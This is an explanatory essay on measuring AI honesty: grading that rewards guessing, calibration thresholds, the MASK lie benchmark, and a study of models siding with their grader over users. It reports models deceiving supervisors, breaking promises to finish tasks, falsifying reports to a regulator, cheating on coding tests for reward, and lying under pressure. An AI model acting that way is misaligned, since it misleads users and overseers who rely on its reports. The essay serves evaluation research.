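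### Why a good test-taker guesses

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ points on average, which is more than "I don't know" scores whenever $p$ is above zero. A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, averages 1/365 of a point. The best policy is always to give the most likely answer, so the target is the mode, even when the mode is unlikely.

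Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric could rank an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained made-up facts.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

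$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above $t$. This is the cutoff for yes-or-no forecasts again, with a wrong answer in place of a false alarm. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for 0.75, which would put the cutoff at two-thirds.)

Suppose a model faces 100 questions and correctly judges that it has a 95% chance of being right on 40 of them, 60% on another 30 and 20% on the last 30. The table compares its expected score with that of an otherwise identical model that always guesses.

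| Stated threshold | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Score | Score if it always guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 62 | 38 | 62 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 56 | 14 | 42 | 24 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 38 | 2 | 32 | −52 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 38 | 2 | 20 | −280 |

Kalai and colleagues call this pattern "behavioral calibration". An evaluator can check for it by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, which helps separate guessing from false belief. A model that guessed only because guessing raised its expected score should stop when the penalty rises. An overconfident model that assigns a 95% chance of being right to each of its answers on the middle 30 questions would still answer 70 questions at a threshold of 0.9, and only 80% of its answers would be right. A model that answers everything at every threshold may be overconfident or may be ignoring the rule, and the evaluator would have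 to ask for its confidence separately to tell which.

### The cutoff a model seems to use

When nobody has stated a threshold, an evaluator can bound the model's own cutoff as for yes-or-no forecasts. The only extra step is to make the model answer the questions it declined, to see how many it would have got right.

Suppose the model in the table answers 70 questions, getting 80% right, and abstains on 30. When the evaluator makes it answer those 30, it gets 20% right. If the model's probabilities are accurate, its cutoff for answering is between 20% and 80%. If it got 60% right on the hardest questions it chose to answer, the range narrows to between 20% and 60%. The model is therefore behaving as if it would lose between 0.25 and 1.5 points for a wrong answer.

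*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page summarising Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered "Unsure" 55.2% of the time and was wrong 12.1% of the time on a multilingual test of facts. If the other 32.7% were right, the model was right on 73% of the questions it answered, so its cutoff was at most 73%, again assuming accurate probabilities. The page calls the model well calibrated, but these figures can't establish that, because an overconfident model with a cutoff of 90% could also produce them.

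Whether guessing would have improved the model's score depends on the grading rule. Suppose the model had guessed on the questions it declined and got 20% of them right. Under right-or-wrong grading, its score would have risen from 32.7% to 43.7%. With a penalty of one point for each error, its score per 100 questions would have fallen from 20.6 to −12.5.

### Are incentives the main cause?

The survey of benchmarks shows that an incentive to guess exists, but not that it made any particular model guess. The best causal evidence comes from changing the reward. Damani and colleagues made a model much better calibrated by penalising misplaced confidence. Kalai and colleagues also point to GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training and less so after reinforcement learning.

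Models have continued to guess since that paper was published. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which its later model Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. This looks more like a different target than a false belief, since the model had some information about its own uncertainty and left it out. The finding doesn't show that grading caused this behavior.

Kalai and colleagues discuss several other causes of false answers. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated model straight after its initial training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Training data also contain errors, and some models are bad at particular tasks. In ten attempts at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 gave answers of 2 or 3, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1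 spelled out the word and reached the correct answer of 1.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, go further and argue that hallucination is mathematically inevitable, listing grading as only one of four sources. One of their proofs takes any list of models that a computer could generate and constructs a task on which every model fails somewhere. It works out what each model would output for a certain question and declares a different answer correct. But "I don't know" would also count as a failure, so the theorem shows only that no model can answer everything correctly, not that models must state falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample to the stronger claim: a program that answers what it can with a database of known answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

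So incentives are a poor explanation of why a model lacks knowledge, but a good one of why it answers anyway.

Replacing right-or-wrong grading with a score that rewards honest probabilities may also not be enough if only first place matters. Suppose the answers to 100 forecasting questions all depend on one election, which either party is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster says 50% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A forecaster who answers every question as if one party were certain to win scores 0 if that party wins and 1 if it loses. That forecaster's expected score is 0.5, twice as bad as the honest one's, but they have an even chance of beating a field of honest rivals.

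In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn that benchmarks could select language models for this kind of boldness. They quote the winner of a 2022 contest for people, who admitted to structuring answers to "maximize my probability of winning". It is unclear whether current models do anything similar, and Paleka and colleagues doubt that the models' forecasts are consistent enough to do so. An evaluator can guard against such gambling by testing forecasters on several separate periods, since a gambler is unlikely to be lucky in all of them.

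### Serving the grader or the user

Sometimes the different target is the grader's approval. An evaluator can't detect this from behaviour while the grader and the users want the same thing. If both want honest reports, a model that aims to serve its users and one that aims for the grader's approval will both report honestly. Their outputs are identical, so training can't favour one over the other.

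*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. If the prompt simply tells a capable model about its grader, the model may not believe the claim or may recognise a test. When a prompt for GPT-5.5 set up a conflict between what the grader would reward and what users would prefer, the model treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code users would prefer.

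The researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of invented memos, news articles and transcripts. These documents describe what the grader and others prefer but never show a model acting on those preferences, so the fine-tuned model has no such behavior to imitate. Early experiments revealed another problem. If the documents describe a coding style that the grader likes, a model that aims to please users may infer that users like it too.

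The solution was to train two copies of the same model on opposite conflicts. For one copy, the grader prefers a feature $f$ and the users prefer its alternative. For the other, the preferences are swapped. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy produces $f$, the measure is

$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users don't})-R(\text{users want } f,\ \text{grader doesn't}).$$

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader.

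To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each version was trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already tended to.

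They then studied four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On harmless matters of coding style, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew over the run. Its choices in conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

In another test, run on an early and a late checkpoint, honesty conflicted with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

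| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In a second test, the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator. The difference was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before the fine-tuning, so documents about a grader that rewards finishing hardly changed its behaviour. Nearly all the difference came from the opposite documents, which cut the rate to 9% even though they described leaders who wanted the task finished. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents cut the rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more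 honest in general. Comparing the two copies removes this side effect only if it is equally strong in both.

In one transcript, chosen as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled in its reasoning that leadership considered a broken commitment a failure. It then worked out that an honest report would fail the grader's tests, and called its own plan "explicit deception". This case involves both a different target and dishonesty, because the model aimed for the grader's approval and misled its supervisor to get it.

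The results come from one training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and the model had no safety training, so they don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The fine-tuning may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. Some documents may have been more convincing than others, which could bias the measured preference for the grader, though it wouldn't easily explain why that preference grew between checkpoints. Getting the method to work took many revisions of the documents and the training recipe, so finding no difference in a new model might only mean that the documents hadn't changed its beliefs.

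An independent check came from two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained with rewards they could earn by cheating on coding tests. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

### Comparing statements with beliefs

To show that a model lied, an evaluator needs to know what the model believed. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is made with the intent that someone accept it as true. An inaccurate model has false beliefs but can report them honestly.

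MASK therefore asks about the same fact in two settings. One prompt puts the model under pressure to say something false, for example by asking for a press statement that would suit a company better than the truth. Neutral prompts ask about the fact directly, three times. For yes-or-no facts, MASK also asks two related questions to check that the model's other answers are consistent with its neutral ones. If the neutral answers disagree, MASK records "no belief" and doesn't count the pressured statement as a lie. Another language model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claims. On 150 examples, the final labels matched human labels 86.4% of the time.

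Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on 1,500 examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Grok 2 in 63.0%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but also to lie more (correlation between computing power and honesty −0.60). A test that checked only facts would have made these models look more honest.

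Later scores vary widely. Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, gives Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning 95, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 72 and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 45. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) used a normalised version of the measure and found scores of around 45% for most of the models it compared and 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 53.6% to 81.2% without retraining, by adjusting the model's internal activity as it wrote.

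The leaderboard score is 100 minus the percentage of lies, so evasions and missing beliefs, which make up about 25% to 35% of responses, count the same as honest answers. A model that lies in 35% of cases, is honest in 35%, and evades or has no belief in 30% scores 65, although it lies in half the cases where it has a belief and takes a position.

Companies use these numbers to make claims about deception. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) defines deception as knowingly making false statements "intended to be received as true", and measures it with MASK. According to the blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI set a 50% limit for dishonesty and then released a coding model that scored 71.9%.

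But MASK doesn't check in each case whether the model intended to deceive. Ren and colleagues tried to account for intent by choosing scenarios in which a false statement could plausibly deceive somebody. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that this is enough. In one scenario, the model plays a secret service agent, and the president asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that all was well, but it also described its ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked models whether MASK's prompts resembled real use, the larger and newer models mostly answered no.

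An actor who says something false on stage isn't lying to the audience. Similarly, if a model is writing fiction, its target is what the character would say. Ren and colleagues found that GPT-4o's later admissions of lying agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of cases. That supports the claim that the model knew its statements were false, but it doesn't rule out fiction, because an actor would also admit after the play that the lines were false.

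The pressure prompt may also change the model's belief. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to persuade the model otherwise. After MASK prompts, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always got it to identify itself as Gemini again. In both cases the model contradicted what it would normally say about itself, but in the Qwen case it may have believed what it was told.

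Some cases are borderline even when the model's belief is clear. In one MASK example, a user's draft says that George Washington Carver is best known for inventing peanut butter, and the model continues the draft. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested an automatic lie detector that counted this as asserting the claim, while the reference judge classified it as no commitment. Eleven of the detector's 13 false alarms on such tasks were of this kind. The model had answered "How might this text continue?", which has a different right answer from "What is Carver known for?"

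Smith and colleagues recommend testing what a model does in closely related situations. Their example is a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it has probably learned a habit and isn't thinking about what the owner believes. An evaluator could similarly tell a model that its listener already knows the truth. A model that lies to be believed should then stop making the false claim, whereas one playing a part or following a habit may well keep making it.

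### Does a different target excuse the model?

Suppose a model shares the builder's belief about the renovation, with a median of 10 weeks. Its training rewarded only answers that were almost exactly right, so it gives the most likely value, 3.7 weeks. Its belief is accurate, and it isn't trying to deceive anyone. It hasn't lied by the definition Ren and colleagues use. But a client who treats the answer as an ordinary estimate and rents a flat for four weeks will probably have to extend the lease.

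People who ask how long a job will take usually plan around the answer, and few of them want a figure that the job will exceed five times out of six. The client didn't say which summary to give, and any single number leaves something out. That would be a reasonable defence of the model's answer if the mean, median and mode were close together, but it is much weaker here. Almost any number is the best answer for some target, so a target that nobody mentioned in advance does little to justify an estimate.

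Whether a guess is misleading also depends on the setting. In an exam where a blank earns nothing, the examiner knows that students guess and doesn't take a date as a claim to know it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday hasn't agreed to those rules, so the same guess is misleading there, even though the model's belief and target are the same as in the exam.

The answer of 3.7 weeks is therefore misleading but not a lie, and the developers who chose the reward are mostly responsible for it. If they learn that users misread such answers and say nothing, they are being dishonest. The model would be dishonest too if it explained the number correctly to a neutral questioner but hid its meaning from a client whose mistake was useful to the model. An evaluator can test for this by asking the model in both settings what the number means.

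One more sentence in the model's output would avoid the problem: "The most likely duration is just under four weeks, but half of such jobs take more than ten weeks."
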